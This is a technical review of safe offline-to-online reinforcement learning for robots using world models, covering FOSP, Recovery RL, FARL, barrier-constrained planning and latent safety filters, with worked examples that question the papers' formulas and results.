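$$u(s) \leftarrow \max\big\{\mathbf{1}\{s \text{ is feasible}\},\ \gamma_u\,u(s')\big\}$$

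This target can't be the chance of a violation, because it is 1 in every feasible state. It can't be the chance of avoiding one either, because it is also close to 1 just before a crash if the robot soon gets back to a feasible state. The printed target may be a typing error, but anyone rebuilding the method from the paper would have to use Ganai and colleagues' target instead.

The learning speeds also differ. Ganai and colleagues' convergence proof requires the estimate of $\varphi$ to learn more slowly than the critics and the policy, so that it converges to the risk under the safest policy. When they made it learn faster, it tracked the risk under the current policy, and the policy became overcautious and earned less reward. Cao and colleagues deliberately make it learn faster, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ against $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for the policy and critics. The proof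 therefore doesn't apply to FOSP. It also covers only finitely many states and actions.

### Weighting the logged actions

During the offline stage, the policy imitates logged actions with the weight

$$w = u\,e^{\beta_1 A^r(s,a)} + (1-u)\,e^{-\beta_2 A^c(s,a)}$$

$A^r$ is the action's reward advantage, as in FISOR, and $A^c$ is its cost advantage. Both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are 10.

This weight can ignore danger in states that look safe. Suppose $u = 0.9$ and the log contains two actions with a reward advantage of 0.2. One has $A^c = 0$, and the other raises the expected cost by 0.5. Their weights are

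$$0.9\,e^{2} + 0.1\,e^{0} \approx 6.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\,e^{2} + 0.1\,e^{-5} \approx 6.65$$

The policy therefore copies the higher-cost action almost as readily as the other. In a feasible state, FISOR would give zero weight to an action it predicts will lead out of the feasible region.

Cao and colleagues present this weight as the exact solution to their problem, but the general result that they cite gives a different one. For $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, it is a single exponential of the combined goal:

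$$w^* = \exp\big(\beta\,[\,u\,A^r(s,a) - (1-u)\,A^c(s,a)\,]\big)$$

The two formulas agree only when $u$ is exactly 0 or 1. In the example, the exact weights are about 6.05 and 3.67, so the costlier action would lose 39% of its weight instead of 1.5%.

FOSP's policy loss also includes an augmented Lagrangian penalty on $V^c(s)$, with a cost limit of zero. As printed, this penalty depends on the state but not on the action, so it cannot favor one action over another in the same state. It could still influence which states the policy moves towards if training accounts for how the policy's actions change its imagined rollouts.

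Cao and colleagues say they replace soft constraints with hard ones, and their goal does require $V^c(s) = 0$ in every feasible state. But $V^c$, $u$ and both advantages are outputs of neural networks trained partly on imagined data, and the method never checks them against the real environment before the robot acts. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the policy satisfies the constraint only in expectation and may sometimes leave the feasible region.

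### Keeping the old policy while training a new one

Once the robot starts acting, further training can damage a policy that already works. Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023) explain in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that new experience differs from the logged data, and that early updates can destroy useful behaviour before the policy has learned anything better. Continuing with the offline algorithm is a poor alternative because its conservatism limits what the policy can learn from new experience.

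Zhang and colleagues propose freezing the old policy and training a new one alongside it. In each state, both policies output an action, and the critic's estimates determine how likely each action is to be taken. This method beat the alternatives on most of 15 simulated maze and movement tasks. Performance fell clearly when the old policy was allowed to keep training. The tasks had rewards but no safety costs.

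FOSP adapts the idea by including cost in the score:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \frac{Q^r(s,a)}{Q_{\max}} - \frac{Q^c(s,a)}{C_{\max}}$$

The denominators are the largest possible discounted reward and cost. A softmax then turns the two scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{old}) = \frac{e^{\tilde Q(s,a_{\text{old}})/\alpha}}{e^{\tilde Q(s,a_{\text{old}})/\alpha} + e^{\tilde Q(s,a_{\text{new}})/\alpha}}$$

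The temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly the scores matter. Suppose the old policy's action has a normalised reward of 0.45 and a normalised cost of 0.05, for a score of 0.4. The new policy's action has a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0.3, for a score of 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.1$,

$$P(\text{old}) = \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{3}} \approx 0.73$$

The robot still takes the new policy's action 27% of the time, even though that action has a lower score and six times the predicted cost. Over ten such choices, the robot would have about a 96% chance of taking the new policy's action at least once.

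A higher reward can also make up for a higher cost in this score. If the new action's normalised reward were 0.8 instead of 0.6, its score would be 0.5, and the softmax would choose it 73% of the time at the same predicted cost. Cao and colleagues call this mechanism safe policy expansion, but it never rules out an action for being too dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues show that the softmax maximises the expected score plus $\alpha$ times the entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Its random choices therefore give up some immediate value in exchange for exploration. In a task with no safety risks, this only loses some reward, but on a robot it can cause a collision.

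It isn't clear how random FOSP's choices are. Cao and colleagues list the temperature as 10. Normalised scores differ by at most 2 when rewards are not negative, so at $\alpha = 10$ the better action could never have more than a 55% chance of being chosen. The intended value is probably 0.1, because Zhang and colleagues use an *inverse* temperature of 10 for their maze tasks, and Cao and colleagues also call $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ temperatures, although they multiply by them rather than divide.

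Even at 0.1, the normalisation leaves the choice nearly random. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a maximum cost of 1 per step and FOSP's discount factor of 0.997, $C_{\max}$ is about 317. An action that immediately leads to ten extra steps of collision scores only 0.03 lower than an otherwise equal action, so the softmax would still choose it about 42% of the time.

The new policy learns with a different weight from the one used offline:

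$$w = u\,\beta_1 A^r(s,a) - (1-u)\,\beta_2 A^c(s,a)$$

This weight no longer keeps the policy close to the logged behavior. It can also be negative, in which case training makes an action less likely, whereas the offline weight is always positive and only sets how strongly the policy imitates a logged action. The world model, the critics and the reachability estimate continue to train throughout fine-tuning on a mixture of the log and the new attempts.

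The paper does not make clear when the robot switches between policies. The main text describes a choice in every state, but the pseudocode seems to choose one policy for each whole episode. This matters early on, when the new policy has had little training. Choosing in every state would mix the new policy's actions into every episode, while choosing once per episode would give it full control of some episodes.

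### Results in simulation

Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five image-based Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The robot has to drive to a series of targets (Goal), press the right button among moving obstacles (Button), or push an object to a target (Push). "Point" is a simple robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards, while "Car" has two independently driven wheels. The number at the end of each task's name is its difficulty level.

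Each task had a log of 600 trajectories, 200 each from the safe, unsafe and random policies. FOSP trained for one million steps offline and half a million online, with five random seeds. SafeDreamer, Recovery RL and Dreamer went through the same two stages. Recovery RL switches to a recovery policy when the predicted cost is too high, and Dreamer does not account for cost. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, older online methods without a world model, trained for ten million steps. The table shows the final reward followed by the final cost per episode.

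| Task | FOSP | SafeDreamer | Recovery RL | Dreamer | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 21.5 / 0.20 | 19.2 / 0.02 | 12.6 / 0.80 | 25.8 / 85.1 | 22.3 / 45 | 19.5 / 29 |
| PointButton1 | 18.1 / 2.10 | 10.7 / 4.50 | 6.3 / 2.80 | 20.8 / 157.9 | 17.1 / 76 | 5.3 / 25 |
| PointPush1 | 13.2 / 0.10 | 10.3 / 0.12 | 3.8 / 0.50 | 14.6 / 26.3 | 3.7 / 35 | 2.9 / 26 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.5 / 0.23 | 12.7 / 0.30 | 2.7 / 0.30 | 18.9 / 290.2 | 13.8 / 51 | 1.8 / 30 |
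| CarGoal2 | 14.5 / 0.07 | 9.8 / 0.09 | 8.9 / 0.13 | 24.1 / 287.9 | 15.5 / 52 | 7.8 / 28 |
| Mean | 16.2 / 0.54 | 12.5 / 1.01 | 6.9 / 0.91 | 20.8 / 169.5 | 14.5 / 51.8 | 7.5 / 27.6 |

The means in the last row are calculated from the rows above. Cao and colleagues report a mean reward of 16.6 for FOSP, but their figures average 16.2. The difference doesn't change the ranking.

FOSP earned 29% more reward than SafeDreamer at about half the cost. Its reward was higher on every task, but its lower average cost comes entirely from the Button task. On the other four tasks, FOSP's mean cost was 0.15 and SafeDreamer's was 0.13. Both numbers are small, and the tables don't include the spread across seeds, so these results don't establish that either method is safer there.

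The offline results show a similar pattern. Before fine-tuning, FOSP had a mean reward of 11.1 and a mean cost of 7.6, while SafeDreamer had a mean reward of 6.7 and a mean cost of 7.8. SafeDreamer was not designed to learn from a log and has no special protection against unlogged actions. FOSP's additions evidently helped it earn more reward from the log, but they barely reduced the mean cost.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are weak comparisons for safety. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was between 25 and 30 on every task, which suggests that its cost limit was set to about 25 rather than zero. A version of SafeDreamer that plans and learns only online is a better comparison. After half a million online steps, it averaged a reward of 13.0 and a cost of 1.8. FOSP did better on both after the same number of online steps.

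However, FOSP also benefited from its log. The safe trajectories came from SafeDreamer policies and the unsafe ones from Dreamer policies, each trained for 1.5 million steps on the same task. The comparison leaves out the experience used to train those policies. This is reasonable if a log already exists, but a company with a new robot would rarely have a log from well-trained safe and unsafe policies.

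### How quickly fine-tuning worked

Cao and colleagues also measured FOSP at several points during fine-tuning and trained a version from scratch without the logged data. The table lists the costs per episode, with the mean reward in the last column.

| Online steps | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 | PointPush1 | PointGoal2 | CarGoal2 | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 9.62 | 18.12 | 7.56 | 1.62 | 7.67 | 11.1 |
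| 20,000 | 3.40 | 8.64 | 1.23 | 1.49 | 1.06 | 3.16 | 11.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 4.87 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 1.37 | 13.4 |
| 500,000 | 0.20 | 2.19 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 16.2 |
| 1,000,000 from scratch | 1.08 | 2.76 | 2.05 | 3.09 | 1.21 | 2.04 | 11.3 |

The comparison with training from scratch is good evidence that pretraining makes online learning faster. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, FOSP earned more reward on every task than the version trained from scratch did after a million. Its cost was also lower on four of the five tasks.

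Whether this amounts to a few trials depends on the task. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, as in Huang and colleagues' tests, the first 20,000 steps, which cut the mean cost by more than half, are 20 episodes. Most of that improvement came from the Push task. The full half million steps would be 500 episodes, nearly as much experience as the log contained. On the real robot arm, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned for only 40 training steps.

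Freezing the old policy did not completely prevent early setbacks. On PointGoal1, the cost more than doubled during the first 20,000 steps and was still 2.72 after 50,000. The reward also fell slightly on the Button and Car tasks over the first 20,000 steps. These setbacks could have occurred because the second policy chose some of the actions while it was almost untrained, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

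### What each component contributed

Cao and colleagues removed or replaced four components one at a time on PointGoal2 and plotted the average over five seeds:

- Without the expectile value loss, the policy performed worse after offline training.
- Without policy expansion, the change from offline to online training was less stable.
- Without the reachability estimate, overall performance fell.
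- With a feasibility value function in place of the augmented Lagrangian, the policy kept to the cost constraint less well.

All four components therefore seem useful, at least on this task. The value loss helped even though it doesn't exclude unlogged actions as implicit Q-learning does. Imitating logged actions offline may be enough, since the policy then tends to propose actions close to the logged ones. Nobody has compared FOSP's loss with one that uses only logged actions, which would show how much the difference matters.

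The experiment also doesn't show whether the world model was necessary, because every version had one. Cao and colleagues left out offline methods without a world model, arguing that such methods learn slowly from images. A model that fails to encode a small obstacle can't predict a collision with it, and Huang and colleagues give indirect evidence that the model's quality matters. They found that SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost depended strongly on the size of its latent state and on how training weighted image reconstruction.

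### New hazards and new appearances

Fine-tuning is meant to help with situations that the logged data does not cover. Cao and colleagues tested one such situation by training FOSP offline on PointGoal1 and then fine-tuning it for half a million steps on PointGoal2, which has more hazards and more kinds of them. The initial cost was slightly higher than in the original environment but fell quickly. FOSP ended with more reward than SafeDreamer and had lower costs during fine-tuning.

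FOSP also adapted to two tasks in which the target and obstacles gradually become invisible, so the robot has to remember where they were. It again earned more reward than SafeDreamer, with costs close to zero.

Adapting to a change of appearance was much harder. Cao and colleagues moved the policy from PointGoal1 to a version of the same task set among buildings, where the robot must avoid areas marked in red and reach a parking space. The robot struggled to recognise both the hazards and the target. The researchers also expect the method to fail if the obstacles and targets swap colours, because the robot would probably mistake one for the other.

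These results limit the original claim to hazards that look similar to those in the log. FOSP can adapt to more of these hazards or to a new arrangement of them. If the hazards look different, the encoder may produce misleading latent states, which both the cost critic and the reachability estimate depend on. The log then gives little protection during the first real attempts, when the robot has the least experience of its new surroundings.

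### Safe data, unsafe policy

Cao and colleagues found that logs with more safe behaviour produced less safe policies when they varied the proportions of safe and unsafe trajectories on PointGoal2, keeping every log at 600 trajectories. Mostly safe data produced aggressive policies that earned high rewards and often violated the constraint, while mostly unsafe data produced timid policies with low rewards and low costs.

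They attribute this to the world model. If the log contains only safe behaviour, a model that predicts zero cost everywhere fits the data perfectly. The policy then trains without any predicted danger and learns to drive straight through hazards. If the log contains only unsafe behaviour, the model predicts danger almost everywhere, and the policy learns to do very little. Adding random trajectories reduced both problems, probably because they show hazards and safe areas from more positions.

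This makes it risky to remove unsafe trajectories from a log before training a world model on it. Removing them can help a policy that simply imitates the log, but FOSP's cost decoder learns to recognize hazards from them. PROCO's written safety rule would avoid this problem, but PROCO can't yet learn from camera images.

Fine-tuning did not fully make up for a poor log. Policies trained on mostly safe data behaved more aggressively at the start of the online stage, and the mix of data in the log still affected the results after 800,000 online steps. Policies trained on 900 trajectories also did better than those trained on 300, though the gains shrank as the log grew.

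Cao and colleagues list FOSP's need for a large, balanced log as a limitation that may be undesirable in safety-critical applications. For the robot arm, a person could deliberately knock over blocks to provide the missing examples. A hospital or car maker can't stage real accidents, so its log is likely to contain mostly safe examples, and training on such logs made FOSP's policies aggressive.

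## Checking each action with the world model before it is taken

FOSP weighs predicted cost against predicted reward, so a high enough reward can outweigh a likely collision. Fine-tuning also requires exploring actions with uncertain outcomes. A policy trained this way will sometimes propose dangerous actions, so the remaining approach uses a separate prediction to check each action before the robot takes it.

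A safety filter checks each action before the robot takes it. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the filter consists of a monitor that evaluates each proposed action and a mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. A world model can serve as the monitor because it predicts an action's consequences.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) argue that training one policy both to earn reward and to reduce risk creates a conflict that can make the policy worse at its task. In *Recovery RL*, they therefore train a task policy only to earn reward and a separate recovery policy only to reduce risk.

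A safety critic, trained on a log that includes violations, estimates how unsafe each action is in a given state. FOSP's reachability estimate is learned in much the same way but rates only the state. When the critic's estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead.

In six simulated tasks, this method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid small obstacles, the ratio was about three times as high.

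Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded which policy was in control when violations occurred. In a simulated task where a gripper pulls one block out of a group without toppling the others, the recovery policy was already active in at least 95% of violations. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy took over too late or failed to prevent the violation. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was not active in any of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger each time. A better critic would help on the physical robot but might do little in the simulated task.

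### How FARL works

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, use a world model as the monitor while a robot fine-tunes its policy in the real environment. Their method, FARL, aims to prevent failures that a person would have to put right, such as a broken glass or an object knocked out of reach. It works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations of the task, of recoveries from near-failures, and of failures.
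2. Train the task policy on the task demonstrations and the recovery policy on the recoveries. Both start by imitation and then improve through offline reinforcement learning.
3. Train a world model, which also predicts violations, on the task and failure demonstrations.
4. Fine-tune the task policy in the real environment. Before each action, use the world model to imagine the task policy continuing for $H$ steps, and switch to the recovery policy if the predicted violations exceed a limit.

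The quantity that FARL compares with the limit is

$$C_H = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{H} \gamma^i\, \hat c_{t+i}\Big]$$

where $\hat c_{t+i}$ is the predicted violation $i$ steps ahead. Suppose the model predicts violation probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the proposed action and the three after it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $C_H$ is $0.081 + 0.219 = 0.30$. If the limit is 0.2, the recovery policy takes over, even though the proposed action is harmless in itself.

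The world model and the recovery policy stay frozen during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues had too little failure data to keep training the recovery policy, and found that freezing it made exploration safer. Freezing also prevents a bad update from weakening the check. But the model's errors persist while the task policy moves into new situations. FOSP instead updates its world model after every attempt.

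FARL also differs from Recovery RL in what the task policy learns from an intervention. Recovery RL records the proposed action as if the robot had taken it, so that the task policy can associate its proposals with what followed. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely extracted the block. FARL instead records the recovery action, so the task policy can learn directly from the safer choice.

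### FARL in simulation

To test the method, Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four simulated robot-arm tasks. In Bounded Push, the arm pushes a puck to a target and fails if the puck leaves the workspace. Bounded Soccer has the same rule for a rolling ball. In Fragile Push Wall, the arm must move a fragile object to a target behind a wall without letting the object touch the wall. In Obstructed Push, the arm must avoid a vase.

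The training data for each task included 20 task demonstrations, 120 recovery demonstrations and between 20,000 and 200,000 sequences containing failures. The failures came from adding random noise to the pretrained policy, so that they would resemble the mistakes it was likely to make during fine-tuning. This makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar failures. The results also exclude the failures in the training data.

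The main comparison was with Uni-O4, the offline-to-online method that FARL extends, which doesn't include a safety check. Over a million steps of fine-tuning, FARL had 43.6% fewer failure episodes on average and earned similar or higher rewards, but many failures remained. The table shows failure episodes per million steps for FARL and for two versions of it that each have one part replaced. The means are calculated from the rows above them.

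| Task | FARL | Recovery RL's critic as monitor | Planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |
| Mean | 1,784 | 2,337 | 2,279 |

On Fragile Push Wall, FARL failed about once every 295 steps. Li and colleagues' real robot takes about five actions a second. At that speed, a million steps would take 56 hours, and a person would have to intervene 16 to 61 times an hour, depending on the task.

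Replacing the world model with Recovery RL's simpler critic increased failures on every task, by 92% in Bounded Soccer. Li and colleagues conclude that simulating the next few steps predicts failures better than a single learned estimate, particularly when objects keep moving. On Obstructed Push, however, the increase was smaller than the spread between FARL's runs.

The other version used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a planning method that samples many action sequences. It discarded the sequences that the world model predicted to be unsafe, then chose the most rewarding of the rest. This version had more than twice as many failures as FARL in Bounded Soccer. Li and colleagues suggest that the recovery demonstrations contain manoeuvres that planning is unlikely to find.

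Thananjeyan and colleagues found the reverse in their block task, where planning with a learned model worked much better than a learned recovery policy. But their recovery policy was trained to minimise the critic's estimates, so the critic's errors affected what it learned. FARL's recovery policy started with 120 examples of successful recoveries, which may explain the difference.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained policies with three standard safe learning methods, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. FARL's average return was 2,829, while the best of the three averaged 410. This comparison covers only reward, so it doesn't show which method was safest.

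### FARL on a real robot

The real-world trials used a Franka arm on three tasks. The first was a version of Fragile Push Wall. In the second, the arm pushed an object while a person moved a decorative flower into its path. In the third, it kicked a ball across uneven turf without letting it roll out of bounds. A person spent 30 to 60 minutes per task collecting all three kinds of demonstrations, and deliberately steered the robot into failures to produce the failure examples.

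During 50 episodes of fine-tuning per task, FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average compared with Uni-O4. The measure counts every step spent in a failure state, so a long collision counts more than a brief one, and the percentage may not equal the reduction in separate accidents.

Li and colleagues also report that FARL raised performance by 11.3%. That figure compares each policy with its own starting point, and the same calculation gives 15.0% for Uni-O4:

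| Task | FARL, before → after | Uni-O4, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile Push Wall | 350 → 364 | 343 → 369 |
| Disturbed Push | 321 → 385 | 263 → 308 |
| Bounded Soccer | 579 → 639 | 513 → 616 |

FARL finished with a higher return on two of the three tasks, but it also started with a higher return. Li and colleagues write on the project page that both methods started from the same pretrained policy, so the initial gap probably reflects variation between episodes. The trials are good evidence that the check reduced failures without much loss of reward, but not that it made the robot learn faster.

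### What FARL's theorem assumes

Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the check should also improve performance. Let $p_{\text{risk}}$ be the probability that the task policy proposes a risky action, and $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ the probability that the recovery policy's action is unsafe. Their theorem states that

$$\Delta J_{\text{FARL}} \ge \Delta J_{\text{baseline}} + \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{risk}}\big]\,\delta\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}}) - O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}})$$

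where $\Delta J$ is the improvement in reward. The theorem assumes that safe actions have a higher reward advantage than risky ones by at least $\delta$. If 10% of proposals are risky, $\delta = 2$ and $\epsilon_{\text{rec}} = 0.05$, the gain is 0.19 before the final correction.

If, as assumed, safe actions already earn more reward, replacing risky actions with safe ones will increase the reward. This assumption is plausible when a failure ends the episode and forfeits the remaining reward. It can be false when a risky shortcut usually succeeds, such as pushing an object close past the vase, because safety and reward then conflict.

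The original assumption also concerns safe actions in general, but a recovery policy could choose safe actions that achieve nothing, such as backing away every time. In a later workshop version, Li and colleagues fix this by assuming that the recovery policy's own safe actions have a higher advantage than the task policy's risky ones.

Even then, the proof compares actions at a single step. It measures the baseline's improvement by the average advantage of the task policy's own actions, which is zero by definition. The result therefore describes the benefit of substituting actions but not how much the task policy learns from them. It also does not limit the number of failures.

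### A safety constraint at every step of a plan

FARL decides whether to accept an action after a policy proposes it. A planner can instead search for a good action sequence among those that satisfy a safety constraint. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) does this with a world model trained only on logs. SafeDreamer's planners also search for safe sequences, but their model learns online.

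Younger used DSRL logs for two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, and cut each trajectory off at its first violation. A network learns to predict the distance to the nearest hazard, which the logs provide through simulated distance sensors. Subtracting a safety margin $\epsilon$ from this distance gives $h$, which is positive when the robot is outside the margin. (The danger measure in FISOR has the opposite sign.) Every step of a plan must then satisfy

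$$h(\text{next}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(\text{now})$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$. This is a control barrier condition, and it limits how quickly the robot can approach a hazard.

With a margin of 0.2 metres, a robot 0.7 metres from a hazard has $h = 0.5$, so the next value must be at least 0.475 and the robot can move at most 2.5 centimetres closer. At 0.3 metres, $h$ is 0.1 and the limit shrinks to 5 millimetres. If the robot is already inside the margin, at 0.1 metres, $h$ is −0.1 and it has to move at least 5 millimetres away. A plan that starts outside the margin and satisfies the condition at every step can approach the margin but never enter it.

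However, this barrier depends only on distance, and a fast vehicle may be unable to keep satisfying it. Suppose a car is 20 metres from a wall, moving at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. With no margin and steps of 0.05 seconds, the condition lets the car advance 1 metre in the first step, which is just enough at that speed. The next step allows only about 0.95 metres, and the car covers more than that even under full braking. As *Physical AI* notes, a barrier keeps a system safe only if some feasible action satisfies it.

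The planner improves an initial plan over at most 40 rounds. In each round, it replaces the world model with a linear approximation that is accurate near the current plan, solves the resulting simpler problem, and keeps the new plan if the full model predicts an improvement. Younger limits how sharply the networks' outputs can change, which keeps the approximation errors small. The search only explores plans near its starting point, so a small MPPI planner supplies the initial plan.

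### How Younger's planner performed

Younger compared the planner with two sampling planners, MPPI and the cross-entropy method. All three used the same world models and barrier. The two sampling planners drew 128 times as many sequences as the small MPPI planner that supplies the first plan, to match the computing time. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps and ended at the first violation.

In the main comparison, 21% of episodes ended in a violation with Younger's planner and 25% with each sampler. With 240 paired episodes, these differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the comparison with MPPI runs from 9.0 percentage points fewer violations to 1.5 more. Across all six world models with a ten-step horizon, the violation rate with Younger's planner was only 0.1 points lower than with MPPI and 0.7 points higher than with the cross-entropy method.

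The starting plan mattered far more. The planner violated the constraint in 58% of episodes when it didn't start from an MPPI plan. The new planner's clearest benefit was higher reward. With horizons of 20 and 30 steps, it earned more than samplers given the same amount of time, although at 20 steps much smaller samplers earned similar rewards far faster.

On PointGoal1, increasing the margin from zero to half a metre reduced violations from 57% of episodes to 7%, but the average return dropped from a peak of 1.9 to 0.6. On PointGoal2, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at half a metre.

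The crowded layout probably explains the rise. PointGoal2 places ten hazards and ten vases in an area of 16 square metres. With a half-metre margin, the forbidden zones around them total about 35 square metres before allowing for overlaps, so the robot often has no permitted way through. Younger's planner found no acceptable plan nearby on 26% of steps and continued with one that broke the barrier.

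### Warnings without a fallback

For each planner, between 93% and 98% of violations happened within ten steps after the world model flagged a plan as breaking the barrier. A violation followed about one in 30 flagged plans and one in 2,000 unflagged ones. The samplers showed the same pattern, so the useful warnings came from the learned barrier rather than from Younger's planning method.

In 720 episodes with margins of at least 0.1 metres, only 12 of the violations under Younger's planner came without a warning. A fallback that prevented all the others would have cut violations to below 2% of episodes. But Younger's system has no fallback, and building one would be difficult because it would have to act on about 30 flagged plans for every one followed by a violation. If the robot stopped each time, it would make little progress.

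The robot's response to a warning also matters. In tests of a battery-handling robot, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) found that retreating preserved much more task success than holding still. Small corrections to the policy's command were less safe because they kept the battery close to the forbidden region. A weak fallback also forces the filter to intervene more often and confine the system to a smaller set of states, according to *Human-AI Safety* (2024).

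*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the video model already in a robot's policy to predict the result of each short sequence of actions. A small network then scores the risk. If the score is too high, the robot makes a limited move back towards an earlier position and tries again. In simulation, the robot stops after three rejections in a row.

On new scenes from tasks used in training, the check reduced hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success. In 60 staged trials with a real robot arm, hazards fell from 43 to 6. The network had learned from thousands of deliberately produced hazards, and Shan and colleagues added 258 human-checked examples for the real arm.

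The recovery policy can prevent a failure only if the warning comes early enough. FARL's monitor predicts what will happen if the task policy continues, which doesn't show whether the recovery policy could still prevent a failure. The car in the earlier braking example needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If its task policy never brakes, a prediction of ten 0.05-second steps covers only 5 metres, so the first warning comes 5 metres from the wall. Even if the recovery policy brakes immediately, the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

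A safer test is to simulate taking the proposed action and then following the recovery policy. In this example, the test would reject the action that makes stopping impossible, about 10 metres from the wall. More generally, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calls a state recoverable if the recovery policy can reach a safe region without a failure and then stay there. In a deterministic environment, following the recovery policy from a recoverable state always leads to another recoverable state. A filter that accepts only actions leading to recoverable states therefore always has a safe fallback.

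This test requires longer predictions. The car takes two seconds, or 40 steps, to stop, and a world model's errors build up over those steps. Some tasks also have few recoverable states. Once the robot in Bounded Soccer has kicked the ball too hard, moving the arm away won't bring the ball back, so the check has to reject the kick. FARL's theorem assumes that the recovery policy can produce a safe action with high probability in any state, which is false once a failure is unavoidable.

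Computing time reduces the warning time further. Younger's planner took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per step at its shortest horizon. A simulation can be paused while the planner runs, but a real robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 40 to 70 centimetres before the planner finished.

### Errors in the check itself

Younger acknowledges that the planner enforces safety in the learned model, not in the environment. The same is true of FARL. If the model wrongly predicts that the arm will miss the vase, the filter allows the action and the recovery policy does not take over.

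Robot world models may be especially prone to this error because successful demonstrations make up much of their training data. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful action sequences and ran them to see which ones failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a published model further trained on its official data predicted success for 80% of the failures. Adding verified failures to the training data lowered this to between 30% and 43% across four training runs. In the run with the lowest figure, the model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, up from 31%. These tests measured task failure, not safety violations, but a filter trained mostly on safe behaviour could make the same kind of mistake.

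More failure examples don't help if the world model's compressed state omits details that determine whether an action is safe. Two camera images may show an obstacle in slightly different places, only one of them dangerous, and the encoder may map both images to the same state. A filter that takes only that state and the proposed action as input will then give the same output for both situations.

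Mootz and colleagues measured this problem by grouping logged transitions with similar codes and actions. If 40 of a log's 100 safe transitions fall into groups that also contain a dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per group must reject those 40 to reject every dangerous transition. In a visual navigation task, they compared three ways of giving the filter information about safety. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels mixed safe and dangerous transitions least, and its filter let the robot reach the most goals. Such an encoder can recover details that the world model discarded, but not details missing from the camera image.

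## Can a world model's errors outside its data be caught?

Anyone who uses a world model for safety assumes that it predicts danger correctly, or at least that some signal shows when its predictions are unreliable. The signal matters because no model is right everywhere outside the log it was trained on. MOPO, MOReL and PROCO all get this signal from an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same log.

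Researchers disagree about how well run-time signals can reveal a world model's errors. Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that a model's errors come mainly from gaps in its data and that signals available at run time can locate them. Khan and Šiljak (2026) describe a test in *Nothing to Disagree About* in which the model's error nearly tripled while the ensemble's disagreement fell. Both papers can be right because they studied different kinds of shift.

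### New actions, new states and changed environments

The robot arm can end up outside its logged data in three ways. The policy may choose a new action in a familiar state, such as a faster sweep beside a block. It may reach a new state, such as a corner that the operator never visited. Or the environment may change so that a familiar action in a familiar state has a new effect, for example if someone replaces a light block with a heavy one that looks the same.

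An uncertainty estimate computed from the old data is a fixed function $u(s,a)$ of the state and action. New states and actions change its inputs, so the estimate can change too. If a block is heavier but looks the same, the inputs and the estimate stay the same, even if the action now has a different effect. Only a model that infers the weight from how the block moves could respond. Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift, and a change in the outcomes of the same inputs concept shift.

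An obstacle of a new shape visibly changes the environment, so an estimate can respond to it if the encoder preserves the difference. However, the encoder may lose that difference. Given an image of an unfamiliar maze, Hansen and Wang's model could place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. Every later prediction then started from the wrong walls.

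### The car that jumps to safety

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of how a world model can hide a hazard. A simulated car moving at constant speed must steer around a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the log doesn't show what happens when a car enters the rectangle. When the model predicts a path into the rectangle, the car jumps to somewhere safe in a later imagined image. A filter trained on such rollouts learns to treat entering the rectangle as safe.

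Checking whether the predicted state resembles logged states misses this error, because after the jump the car is in open space, as it is in much of the log. The transition is unfamiliar, so a check has to include the state and action that led to the prediction.

Seo and colleagues tested this with a log of 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the forbidden area. A filter that checked only how common the latent state was in the log classified 44% of unsafe states as safe. Checking the state and action together reduced this to 12%, and Seo and colleagues' disagreement measure reduced it to 5%.

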